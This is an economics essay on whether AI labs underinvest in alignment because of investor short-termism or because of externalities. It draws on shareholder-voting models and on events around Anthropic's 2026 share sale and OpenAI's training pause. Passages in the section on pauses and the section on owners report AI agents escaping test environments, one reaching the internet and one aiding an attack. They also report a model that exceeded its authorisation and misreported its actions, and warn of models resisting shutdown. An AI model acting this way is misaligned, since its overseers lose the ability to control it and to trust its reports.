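The provider, which is in the position of a frontier lab, may spend too little. Suppose a round of safety training would cost it $12 million and save ten agencies $2 million each, for an industry gain of $8 million. The provider would negotiate its fees only after spending the money. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, it would recover half of each agency's saving, or $10 million in total, so it doesn't do the training. Together, the agencies would be willing to cover the $2 million shortfall, but each negotiates separately and none has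 a reason to pay for the others. When ρ is 0.5 and the agencies also train the model themselves, a provider that captures half the savings collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry.

A patient provider would make the same choice, so this shortfall comes from an externality rather than short-termism, even though everyone who misses out is a paying customer of the provider. The commercial case for safety is therefore incomplete even for ordinary errors.

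More spending by the provider may not make the chatbots safer either. In the model, agencies respond by cutting their own safety training until the total is back where it was, and the total rises only once the provider has done more than the agencies would have chosen. Shifting some of the agencies' existing liability to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. New liability raises safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. If training cannot, the extra cost mainly makes the business less profitable and can reduce safety spending.

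Tsoy finds that several competing providers would charge lower fees than a single provider but invest as much in safety, as long as customers find it costly to switch. In race models, by contrast, competition makes labs less careful. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk, which differs from the failures that chatbot customers pay to avoid. Toxic replies and bad advice are common enough that more data predictably reduces them, and they hurt the firm using the chatbot. A catastrophe may come without warning, and most of its victims would have no contract with anyone in the supply chain, so Tsoy's finding does not extend to loss of control.

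### Buying a share and casting a vote

Whether investors would pay to prevent the more dangerous kinds of failure depends on what they are deciding. A buyer won't pay extra for a lab's shares because of safety she would get without owning them. But a shareholder who casts the deciding vote on a safety programme changes the danger itself, so she may be willing to pay for the programme.

Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion puts a $20 billion safety programme to a vote. A shareholder with $10,000 of its shares would bear about $133 of the cost. If the programme cut her risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth about $10,000 to her at the $10 million value of life that Jones uses. She should vote for it, but she would never give the lab $133 on her own, because her gift would fund only one part in 150 million of the programme and buy her less than a hundredth of a cent's worth of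 safety. A vote avoids this problem because it makes every shareholder pay a share of the cost, as Hart and Zingales (2022) point out in *The New Corporate Governance*.

If the programme goes ahead, spending rises above the shareholder optimum. This kind of voting therefore narrows the externality gap but does not address hidden cuts.

The shareholder in the example is entirely selfish, but her holding is small. Someone with $750,000 of shares would pay up to $10,000 for the same protection, and someone with $15 billion would pay up to $200 million. Companies normally count votes by share, not by person, so a few large, selfish shareholders could outvote millions of small ones.

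Shareholders may also care about other people. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should still concentrate on profit and let shareholders do good with their own money. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree about charitable gifts, which a shareholder can make as well as a company can, but disagree when a company's profit-making causes harm that individuals cannot cheaply undo. Their objection applies well to alignment, because a shareholder who receives a larger dividend from a careless lab cannot use it to make the lab's model safe.

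In their model, a company chooses between a clean and a dirty way of working. A shareholder who gives the harm to others a weight λ, between zero and one, votes for the clean way if

clean profit > dirty profit − λ × harm

Suppose a company can make $100 cleanly or $150 while doing $60 of harm. A shareholder who gives each dollar of harm a weight of λ relative to a dollar of profit votes for the clean option when λ is above 5/6. She would still pay the full $150 for the dirty company's shares, because Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only for decisions they make themselves. A careful lab's shares can therefore sell at a low premium even when its shareholders strongly support care.

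She also wouldn't buy the dirty company to clean it up, since she would pay $150 for a company worth $100 once it was clean. A buyer who cared only about money could offer $120 for the clean company and make it dirty. Each small shareholder would sell, knowing that her own decision would almost certainly make no difference. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift, though they add that changes in American takeover law and practice have made it less of a threat.

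### How much altruism a vote needs

In Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, the same idea leads to a much more optimistic conclusion. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of a company considers a measure that costs d and prevents harm h. She votes for it if

λ[h − (1 − s)d] > s·d

The left-hand side is the benefit to everyone else, minus what the other shareholders pay, multiplied by λ, the weight she gives it. The right-hand side is her share of the cost. When her stake s is tiny, almost any λ above zero is enough, provided the measure does more good than it costs. A majority of slightly altruistic shareholders with small stakes would therefore choose what is best for society.

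Broccardo and colleagues give the example of the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic waste product for $19 million instead of releasing it into the Ohio River, where it did an estimated $350 million of harm. An investor with $500,000 spread across the American stock market would have borne 19 cents of the cost of burning it. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont and would have borne $3.8 million, so to favor burning the waste they would have needed to value a dollar of benefit to others at more than about a cent. Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision. They use the example to argue that large shareholders, whom economists usually praise for keeping managers in check, may vote worse than small ones when a company harms outsiders.

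The λ that a lab's shareholders need to support safety work differs greatly between the two models. Suppose the $20 billion programme would prevent $100 billion of expected harm to outsiders. In the 2017 model, shareholders support it only if λ is above 0.2, however small their holdings. In the 2022 model, an owner of 10% needs a λ of about 0.024, and an owner of $10,000 of shares needs a λ of less than two billionths.

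The difference comes from the assumption about how much of a company's harm a shareholder takes into account. Hart and Zingales scale her sense of responsibility to her stake, so an owner of a millionth of the company feels responsible for a millionth of the harm. Broccardo and colleagues assume she weighs the whole harm, whatever her stake. How far shareholder votes could close the externality gap depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth.

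Both models also assume that shareholders agree on the size of the harm. Under both, a shareholder who thinks the danger is close to zero would vote against the programme, whatever her λ. The race would also be a problem for altruistic shareholders, and Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable for them to do harm that a rival would do if they didn't.

Selling shares in protest is usually less effective than voting. It lowers the price a little, which attracts buyers who care less about the harm, and those buyers then have the votes. In the model of Broccardo and colleagues, investors sell in protest only if at least one of them values the harm prevented at three-quarters or more of the cost of preventing it. For the $20 billion programme, that requires an investor with a λ of at least 0.15. But selling may achieve a little even when most shareholders care nothing for outsiders and a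 vote would therefore achieve nothing.

Refusing to work for the company or buy its products works in much the same way as selling its shares. Broccardo and colleagues expect workers to have more success than customers when the workers are hard to replace, as a lab's leading researchers might be.

### Why such votes are rare

Small shareholders have the same weak incentive to study the risk as voters do. If the shareholder with $10,000 of shares has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, her expected personal gain from voting for the programme is about one cent, too little to justify an evening spent reading about AI risk. Altruism helps here too, because with a λ of just 0.001 the $80 billion net benefit to others would make her vote worth about $80 to her, but only if she already believed the programme would work.

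Someone must also pay to put the proposal on the ballot. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that a fund could do this and charge its investors. If each proposal in the DuPont example had cost $1 million, investors with a λ above 0.003 would have been willing to pay their share, as long as they expected most other shareholders to vote for it.

American rules limit which proposals shareholders can make. In 1951, a court let the Greyhound bus company exclude a proposal to end racial segregation on its buses. Three years later, the Securities and Exchange Commission allowed companies to exclude proposals about their ordinary business, and since the late 1970s it has made an exception for matters of significant public policy. Companies and shareholders still dispute the scope of that exception. A proposal about catastrophic risk has a good case for qualifying, but one about how long to test a particular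 model may look like ordinary business.

Fund managers cast many of the shareholder votes. By Hart and Zingales's figures, institutions owned 60% of publicly traded American shares in 2017 and households owned 27%, down from 80% when Friedman wrote. The law on private pension funds requires managers to act for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits, and many take this to mean financial benefits alone. A manager who reads the law this way could vote against a safety programme that most of the fund's savers wanted. Hart and Zingales think managers should ask savers what they want, but they acknowledge the danger that managers free to pursue other goals would impose their own politics.

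Broccardo and colleagues report that BlackRock, a large asset manager, has started to let investors decide how to vote, and that the firm Engine No. 1 advertises a fund by promoting its voting policy. A saver who switches to such a fund moves votes as well as money, so switching is more effective than only selling a company's shares.

Founders who control the votes can spend on safety when other shareholders object, or refuse to when those shareholders want it. Google and Facebook, now Alphabet and Meta, went public with two classes of shares that let their founders keep control of the votes while owning a much smaller part of the profits. Votes on AI-risk proposals at these companies are therefore a poor measure of what ordinary shareholders want unless the founders' votes are excluded. Anthropic has its own arrangements for control, and it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance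 shareholders' interests against a public mission. According to Axios, this could make some investors value its shares less.

### What investors have been willing to support

Shareholders sometimes vote for social causes against management's wishes. According to Broccardo and colleagues, 20% of environmental and social proposals won a majority in 2021, up from 3% in 2016. Hart and Zingales report that in the same year, 81% of DuPont's shareholders voted to make the company report how much plastic it released, and 64% of ExxonMobil's shareholders asked for a report on whether the company's lobbying was consistent with the Paris climate agreement.

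These votes are modest evidence that investors would support alignment spending. They concerned other subjects, and investors' enthusiasm for social causes may have changed since 2021. They were also mainly votes for disclosure, which costs a company very little, and a shareholder who votes for a report might not vote to give up $20 billion. A report on alignment spending would mainly expose hidden cuts, so this kind of proposal may do more to narrow the myopia gap than the externality gap.

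Experiments come closer to measuring what people would give up. *Do Investors Care About Impact?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2022) tested how much more investors would pay for sustainable investments and whether the amount rose with their impact. Investors would pay substantially more for a sustainable investment, but not significantly more for one with a larger impact. This was true even of people who specialised in investing for social impact. When investors compared several sustainable investments side by side, they responded to which did more good, but not to how much good it did in total. Choosing a sustainable investment made them feel good regardless of its impact, and the researchers conclude that emotion drives the extra payment more than calculation does.

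This result counts against the optimistic voting model, in which a shareholder supports a programme because she considers the full size of a very large harm. If her concern hardly grows with the harm, she may value a programme that prevents $100 billion of damage the same as one that prevents $1 billion. But the experiment was about purchases, and in Hart and Zingales's theory people who ignore harm when they buy shares may still consider it when they vote. The result is therefore better evidence about a careful lab's share price than about how its shareholders would vote.

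Investors also misjudge how much good their money does. Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025), in *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, asked retail investors and academic experts how much of an average person's carbon footprint a €10,000 green investment would offset. The median answer was 10% among investors and 2% among experts, whose most common answer was zero.

If people treat AI safety the same way, a lab could attract money by looking careful and would gain little more by preventing a great deal of harm. Its managers might then prefer a well-known safety team to tests that would delay a release and that nobody outside the lab would hear about.

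### Owners of the whole market

Large funds often own part of nearly every public company, so a disaster caused by one company lowers the value of the rest of their portfolio. According to the universal ownership argument, even a selfish fund should therefore want each company to limit the harm it does to the others. Hart and Zingales give the example of a retailer whose chickens receive antibiotics. The antibiotics raise the retailer's profit, but using them this way makes the drugs less effective, which can hurt other companies in the same portfolio. Frontier labs may end up with many such owners, since Axios expects most institutional investors to hold something close to an index of the large AI companies.

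Suppose a fund owns 1% of the $1.5 trillion lab and 1% of all other companies, which together are worth $60 trillion. A catastrophe would destroy the lab and half the value of the others. The $20 billion programme would make this 0.1 percentage points less likely, which is worth $1.5 billion to the lab's shareholders and $30 billion to those of the other companies. An investor who owned only the lab's shares would vote against it. The fund would pay $200 million and gain $315 million, so it would vote in favour even if it cared nothing about outsiders.

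The fund's managers have less reason to care. If they earn a yearly fee of 0.1% of its assets, the $115 million net gain raises their income by $115,000 a year. Studying AI risk well enough to vote on it could easily cost more than that. Rival funds that own the same companies gain just as much, so the vote doesn't help the fund win customers.

Universal ownership also covers only harm that lowers share prices. Deaths among people who own no shares count only to the extent that companies lose workers or customers. Broccardo and colleagues leave the universal ownership argument out of their model because they want to explain how investors might respond to harm that also falls on people who don't invest. Universal owners could still vote down a programme that mainly protected people who own no shares.

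Investors who own shares in several competing labs may want the labs to raise prices together as well as slow down together. One study of American airlines found that shared ownership had raised fares by 3% to 7%, although later researchers disputed the result. Competition authorities might therefore object if the same few funds pressed every lab to slow down, even if the funds only wanted to protect the rest of their portfolios.

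## What the labs' finances and conduct show

Short-termism and externalities lead to different predictions about how labs behave, and some of these can be tested against events in the second half of 2026. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November and had to disclose its finances, ownership and risks. OpenAI stopped some of its training and held back a new model. The table shows what we would expect to see under each explanation if it accounted for most of the underinvestment.

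| Evidence | If myopia is the main cause | If the externality is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| A lab with founder control and plenty of cash | It spends close to the shareholder optimum, and little shortfall remains | It still falls far short |
| Investors' response to warnings of catastrophe | They would pay more for a lab that could prove it was careful | They pay extra only for care that protects the lab |
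| Safety budgets | Labs would publish them if investors could trust the figures | Labs gain little by publishing them |
| Pauses and delays | Managers avoid them when about to sell shares | Investors dislike them when outsiders get most of the benefit |
| Different kinds of owner | Labs with patient owners take more care | Patience makes little difference unless owners also care about outsiders |

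Investors who doubt the danger would often behave as the right-hand column describes, so behavior that matches that column is not always evidence of the externality.

### How much pressure is Anthropic under?

In Stein's model, managers who don't care about today's share price fund every project that pays for itself, and Anthropic's founders are well placed to ignore the price. According to The Tech Portal, the seven co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes, so public shareholders cannot outvote them and a hostile buyer cannot take over the company. The newsletter thezvi, in a close reading of the prospectus, notes that this percentage stays the same even if Anthropic issues more ordinary shares, so the founders can raise money without losing control.

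Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, elect four of the seven directors. According to the newsletter thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which will run the company only once enough founders have left. The newsletter also describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trust may shield managers from investors without pressing them to spend more on alignment.

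Anthropic also has plenty of cash. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The public offering then brought in about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times, and a private sale to companies including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia was to add $26 billion. Together these total about $237 billion, over three times the $69.8 billion in purchase and lease payments due within a year.

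Anthropic's total commitments are much larger, at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Even after spending all its cash on them, the company would still need about $658 billion, nearly ten times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The payments are spread over many years, so Anthropic has no urgent need for money, but it must either keep growing quickly or raise more from investors, and in Stein's account that prospect alone creates pressure.

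The founders and the largest shareholders must wait up to a year before selling freely, and most other holders up to 180 days. But employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Stein's formula gives a hurdle rate of about 22% for a manager who sells a tenth of her shares, even if investors ignore current results, compared with 10% for a founder who sells nothing. The founders may budget for the long term, but employees decide many of the details, such as which tests to repeat before a release.

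### Revenue in place of profit

Anthropic's investors do not seem to mind current losses. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It published the loss on 2 November, set a price range of $70 to $78 a share eight days later, and then sold the shares at $83 each. This fits Stein's view that current earnings matter little at a young company whose profits lie in the future.

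Revenue is more likely to be the figure that managers want to raise. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the owners based their hopes for a valuation above $2 trillion on a forecast of $190–200 billion in revenue for 2028. Investors can use each quarter's revenue to judge whether Anthropic will meet that forecast. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion including staff options and restricted shares, or 88 times its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. If that ratio stayed the same, another $100 million of quarterly revenue would add $8.8 billion to the company's value. If investors thought only a tenth of the extra revenue would last, it would still add $880 million.

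There is some evidence that investors respond in this way. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising roughly 140% in the second, by The Tech Portal's figures. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic's value in prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news, which is about $60 billion at the offer price. In the newsletter's view, the fall was small only because investors already knew that Anthropic's models had lost ground to its rivals'.

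Managers can raise revenue by releasing models sooner. In a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier, as Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. Suppose a model would bring in $2 billion this quarter if Anthropic released it now, but another month of tests would push the release into the next quarter. If Anthropic skipped the tests, investors would see the extra $2 billion but not the skipped tests. Revenue then plays the role of earnings in Stein's model.

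Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two customers without long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). If a model released in a hurry damaged either customer's business, Anthropic could lose a lot of revenue within months, so managers have little reason to skip tests for faults that would surface soon.

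Anthropic's control structure and cash reserves moderately favour externality over short-termism as the explanation. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, the day before trading began, a group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". If they are right, neither a shortage of money nor the threat of a takeover is a good explanation for the lack of safety. The pursuit of revenue growth is a more plausible cause of short-termism, but nobody outside the company has shown that Anthropic cut worthwhile tests to increase revenue.

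### What investors did with the warning

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its public filing to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist being shut down. A few weeks later, its shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, then fell to about $107 by midday.

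Buyers who paid $83 a share had the same warning about extinction as those who paid $111.50 the next day, so the warning cannot explain the 34% rise. A first-day jump mainly shows that a company and its banks set the offer price below what the market would pay. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, opened 11% above its offer price in June, but the difference between the two jumps does not measure how investors feel about extinction.

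Investors may also have learned little from the warning. Companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, partly because it is harder to sue a company over a danger it disclosed. Anthropic's leaders had also already talked about extinction for years. In thezvi's reading, the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem.

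The share sale shows that many people are willing to take on the risk at these prices. Some presumably think the danger is exaggerated, but a buyer can also take it seriously because, as thezvi observes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

Investors' willingness to hold the risk does not show whether they would pay for safety. Measuring that would require offering them a choice, such as between shares in two versions of Anthropic that differed only in that one spent another $5 billion a year on alignment. If investors wanted the extra spending, that version would sell for more. Anthropic offered only one version, and according to Wang and Soni, its draft prospectus did not give the amount it spent on safety research, so an investor who wanted to reward a high budget could not have known whether Anthropic had one. The share price is therefore consistent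 with myopia, an externality or disbelief.

The filing contains better evidence about who would bear the losses. In it, Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is in effect the judgment-proof problem, in which a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause.

Anthropic also warned that a serious accident with any frontier AI could hurt its business by causing public backlash and new rules, even if its own models had done no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Rivals would likewise bear some of the cost of an accident at Anthropic.

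Investors have said little about the warning, and what they have said concerns their own returns. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate issue was what "model misbehavior" meant for AI companies' ability to scale. An investor with that concern would support tests that kept customers and regulators happy, but would have no financial reason to pay for protection that went much further. One analyst's remark is weak evidence, so the filing as a whole favours the externality explanation only slightly, and the jump in the share price adds no evidence.

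### Why not publish the safety budget?

If investors rewarded safety spending, a lab with a large safety budget should want to publish it. Investors would then become suspicious of labs that stayed silent, which should push those labs to publish too. Edmans and colleagues describe this process for earnings. Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that "the market will reward" safe and reliable AI, yet it called the returns on its safety investments unclear and gave no figure for those investments.

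Labs may not disclose their safety budgets because investors would not pay more for a lab with a larger one, or would see it as money taken from growth, as the externality explanation predicts. But investors might value the spending and distrust the reported figure, since a lab could relabel ordinary engineering as safety work. In that case, the lack of disclosure would be evidence for short-termism as much as against it, because outsiders who cannot check a budget could not tell if managers cut it.

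Anthropic published one relevant number that month, in a blog post rather than in the draft. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company said it wanted the public, outside evaluators and governments to see more of how AI develops. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the sample week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share was about 12% for research that AI carried out itself.

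The 6% depends on how Anthropic sorted its work. If computing power advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, so it described its figures as conservative (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). It also cautioned that computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on skilled people than on machines (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*).

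The percentage is hard to convert into dollars because it covers only research, and much of Anthropic's computing power serves customers. In 2025 the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and had operating expenses of $12.65 billion. If all of that computing had been for research and 6% of it had gone to safety, the cost would have been about $440 million, or 3.5% of operating expenses. The actual computing cost at that share would be lower, but salaries and the cost of delay would add to the total. The estimate is also out of date, because Anthropic spent more on computing in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

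The difficulty of checking such numbers may explain some of the silence, but it is unclear how much. Anthropic itself called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. An auditor can count chips and the hours they run, but it is harder to determine what each job was for.

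Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that a lab log every job with the code and data it used, sort the jobs into categories, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. They think this basic method would be too easy to cheat, because a lab could mislabel capability research or run it on somebody else's computers. They argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even if labs tried hard to mislead.

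Such an error may still be too large for an investor interested in safety. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, research with no significant benefit for capabilities uses 4% of all computing power, and research that improves capabilities uses 64%. If the error were six percentage points, the auditor could still show that capability research dominated, but not whether the lab's safety research had doubled or disappeared.

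The safety share a lab reports depends as much on its definition of safety research as on its honesty. Suppose that, of every 100 units of computing power a lab uses for research, four go to pure safety work, two to work that mainly improves safety but also makes models more capable, and five to work that helps both equally. Anthropic's rule would presumably give a safety share of 6%. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities as capability research, so they would put the share at 4%. A lab that counted all the shared work as safety could report 11%. Without a common definition, investors cannot tell whether a lab that reports 11% is more careful than one that reports 4%.

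Because of these problems, a single number might not impress investors, but a lab that expected investors to reward it could still describe its safety programmes in detail and invite auditors in. Anthropic plans to let its outside evaluators monitor these measurements, so investors may eventually have better figures.

Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, according to Boston 25 News, but thezvi reads its prospectus as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. One would expect this contrast if reliability made money and sacrifices for outsiders did not. However, this account of the prospectus is one commentator's reading, and Harrison Rolfes of the data firm PitchBook has suggested that the labs' calls for caution are meant to win over investors. Both may be right if investors like a lab that seems careful but don't want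 to pay for much more care, as the experiments on sustainable investing suggest.

Anthropic's silence about its budget is therefore weak evidence for the externality explanation. It suggests that the company did not expect a large reward for publishing the budget, but without reliable figures, cuts could also go unnoticed.

### Pauses that investors could see

In September 2026, after its AI agents repeatedly broke out of tests, OpenAI announced that it would pause training of its most capable models. One model had escaped a secure test environment and reached the internet, and OpenAI decided not to resume training it. A few days later, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Sam Altman also ruled out listing OpenAI's shares in 2026, citing safety concerns.

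These decisions count against extreme myopia, because a manager who cared only about the next few months would not give up a major release. But they are compatible with pursuing long-term profit. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users what it had done. Customers care a great deal about both, because a business that gives an agent access to its files wants it to open only the ones it has permission to open and to report truthfully what it changed.

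OpenAI also had a lot to lose from another incident. Reuters had counted more than 15 cases involving the company in two months, and Australia's deputy prime minister had called one breach "utterly unacceptable". More breaches could have led to lawsuits and new rules. The pause also cost OpenAI less because it still had other models to sell and released a new one on 22 September. Its shareholders might have approved the pause without giving any weight to outsiders.

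OpenAI's valuation is a poor guide to whether investors approved of the pause. Its shares do not trade on an exchange, so there was no daily price to compare before and after. Private investors set a value only when they buy, and by then months of other news, such as revenue growth and rivals' models, have also affected what they will pay.

The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies that includes many technology firms, lost more than $600 billion in value on 14 and 15 September, just after Amodei's essay called for slower development. Investors worried that a slowdown would lead labs to buy fewer chips. Shares recovered after Amodei and Altman stressed that their companies would not cut investment, and as Meta's new AI assistant attracted buyers.

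If investors had thought a slowdown would save them more on their other shares than it cost them in lost sales, the index should have risen. Amodei's proposal was public, so secrecy cannot explain the fall. This supports the view that shareholders would not pay for much delay even if they could see its purpose. But chip makers lose from slower development even if the labs benefit, and investors were already nervous after an index of semiconductor shares fell 29% between late June and late July. Investors may also have doubted that a slowdown would make anyone safer. The episode is therefore moderate evidence against short-termism, but only weak evidence that the cause was an externality rather than such doubts.

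A comparison of the two labs slightly favours myopia. OpenAI had put off its listing and held back a model, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days after that. Managers under investor pressure would behave this way. However, OpenAI had more incidents to respond to, and there is no sign that Anthropic's models had failed tests as GPT-6.1 Astra had. Dagens PS also cites a report that Opus 5.5 was Anthropic's answer to the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which suggests pressure from a rival.

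Anthropic has also made sacrifices. When the critic Nathan Calvin questioned the company's record, Amodei listed decisions that included delaying the Mythos model, filtering aggressively for biological risks and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The biological filters are the most relevant here because they mainly protect third parties. If they cost Anthropic more than they save it in lawsuits and lost trust, the company is spending more in this area than is best for its shareholders and closing part of the externality gap.

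Calvin's own list included Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and the dropped pledge to pause. The company seems most willing to make sacrifices that leave it at the frontier. The labs' visible sacrifices show that they are not completely short-sighted or indifferent to outsiders. The market's response to the proposed slowdown slightly favors the externality explanation over short-termism.

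### Do different owners behave differently?

If investor pressure were the main problem, one might expect labs with patient owners to be safer than those under pressure from stock-market investors. Five American companies allow a rough comparison. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were private, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were part of listed companies.

The incidents of that summer do not fit this division neatly. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, other labs searched their own systems, and Anthropic, Google and Meta all found that agents had broken out of their test environments. The number of incidents is a poor measure of care, because a lab that searches harder will find more of them. OpenAI now plans to publish regular reports on unauthorised behaviour by its models, and will look worse than a lab that never checks.

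The length of a company's risk warnings is no better a measure. Anthropic devoted about 80 of the 261 main pages of its draft prospectus to risks, and SpaceX about 38 of 277. But xAI is only one part of SpaceX, and a long list of risks may reflect legal caution more than careful engineering.

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, and a nonprofit foundation oversees OpenAI's. Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, but their founders still control them.

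Even if the two public benefit corporations ranked first and second among the five labs, that would be weak evidence, because a random ranking would put them there one time in ten. Founders also choose how to organise their companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, so a good record at Anthropic might be due to their beliefs rather than its structure.

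For now, the comparison of owners supports neither explanation. Following one lab through a change of ownership would be more informative. Anthropic measured its 6% safety share in July, four months before it went public. Most restrictions on selling its stock will have ended by mid-May 2027. If its safety work shrank shortly before then, with no rival about to release a model, investor pressure would be a likely cause. A fall in the percentage alone would not show that safety work had shrunk, because other research could have grown faster.

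### Two statements about slowing down

Anthropic gave different impressions of its willingness to slow down in its prospectus and on the day it listed. According to thezvi, the company told investors that every part of Amodei's plan for pacing development except the outside evaluators had to apply to the whole industry. It also said it would lose to rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own model development.

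On 19 November, Amodei made a unilateral promise. "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems," he wrote, for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe and would remain under human control. He added that Anthropic would not give in to business or political pressure.

The two statements can be reconciled. According to Dagens PS, Anthropic said when it released Opus 5.5 that its call for a slower pace was largely about future models that could fully automate AI research. Amodei could therefore keep his promise while releasing ordinary models as often as before. He could also keep it by deciding that a model was safe enough, since he did not say what evidence would give him confidence or who would check it. The statements would conflict if Anthropic had a model it could not show to be safe and a rival was about to release a similar one, because Amodei's promise suggests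 that Anthropic would wait and the prospectus suggests that it would be reluctant to do so alone.

Anthropic can probably afford to wait. If a delay kept its revenue flat for a quarter in which it would otherwise have grown by 47% again, it would lose about $8 billion in sales, a small part of its $237 billion in cash. Shareholders could not force the founders to hurry. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic warned that founder control could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. A founder may give up short-term profit out of patience alone, but giving up long-term profit as well means giving weight to something other than the value of the shares.

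The same control means that shareholders could not hold the founders to the promise. Neither statement is strong evidence of what Anthropic would do. A company has legal reasons to promise little in a prospectus, and a promise with no deadline or test is easy to make on the day the shares rise by a third. Still, the reason Anthropic gave investors for not slowing down alone was that rivals would overtake it, and that reason does not depend on shareholders being impatient. This modestly favours competition, and therefore the externality, as the explanation for its reluctance to delay.

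## What longer horizons and liability would each change

One imaginary lab is enough to show how much of the shortfall each kind of reform could close. The lab is worth $1.5 trillion and is building a model that could cause a catastrophe. The catastrophe would destroy the lab and do $100 trillion of harm to outsiders. If the lab spends s on alignment, the probability of catastrophe is

p(s) = 1% × e^(−s/$5 billion)

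The risk is 1% if the lab spends nothing, and each $5 billion it spends divides that risk by about 2.7. All of these numbers are assumptions. Nobody has measured how quickly alignment spending lowers the risk, so the calculation can show how the two gaps change but not how large they are.

Patient, fully informed shareholders want the lab to minimise

s + p(s) × $1.5 trillion

The first dollar of alignment spending saves the lab's shareholders $3. They want the lab to keep spending until another dollar saves only $1, which happens at $5 billion × ln 3, or about $5.5 billion. If harm to outsiders is also counted, the first dollar saves $203, and the best amount for society is $5 billion × ln 203, or about $26.6 billion. A manager who counts later payoffs at 40% of their value, as in the strong case of Stein's model, values the first dollar's savings at only $1.20 and stops at about $0.9 billion.

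The myopia gap is therefore $4.6 billion and the externality gap $21.1 billion. The next table adds a scenario in which the law makes the owners pay for all the harm to outsiders. No court could collect that much, but the scenario shows the most that liability could achieve.

| | Alignment spending | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Pressured manager, no liability | $0.9 billion | 0.83% |
| Patient manager, no liability | $5.5 billion | 0.33% |
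| Pressured manager, full liability | $22.0 billion | 0.012% |
| Patient manager, full liability | $26.6 billion | 0.005% |

Longer horizons close less than a fifth of the gap in spending but remove 60% of the excess risk, because the first dollars spent reduce risk the most. Outsiders benefit a great deal, though the lab doesn't spend the money for their sake. They still face $333 billion of expected harm, most of which the lab could prevent by spending another $21 billion.

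### When myopia is the larger problem

In this calculation, the size of each gap depends on a simple ratio:

myopia gap = $5 billion × ln(1/0.4)

externality gap = $5 billion × ln(1 + outside harm/value of the lab)

If the catastrophe did only $0.3 trillion of harm to outsiders, the externality gap would shrink to $0.9 billion, while the myopia gap would stay at $4.6 billion. The two gaps are equal when the harm to outsiders is $2.25 trillion, or one and a half times the value of the lab. Someone who mainly fears costly cyberattacks may therefore blame myopia, while someone who fears loss of control over AI may blame the externality, and both could be reasoning correctly.

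The 40% figure is also a severe assumption. In the milder case of Stein's model, the manager demands a 27% return and counts later payoffs at about 86% of their value. The myopia gap is then only $0.7 billion, and the externality gap is larger whenever the outside harm exceeds about $240 billion.

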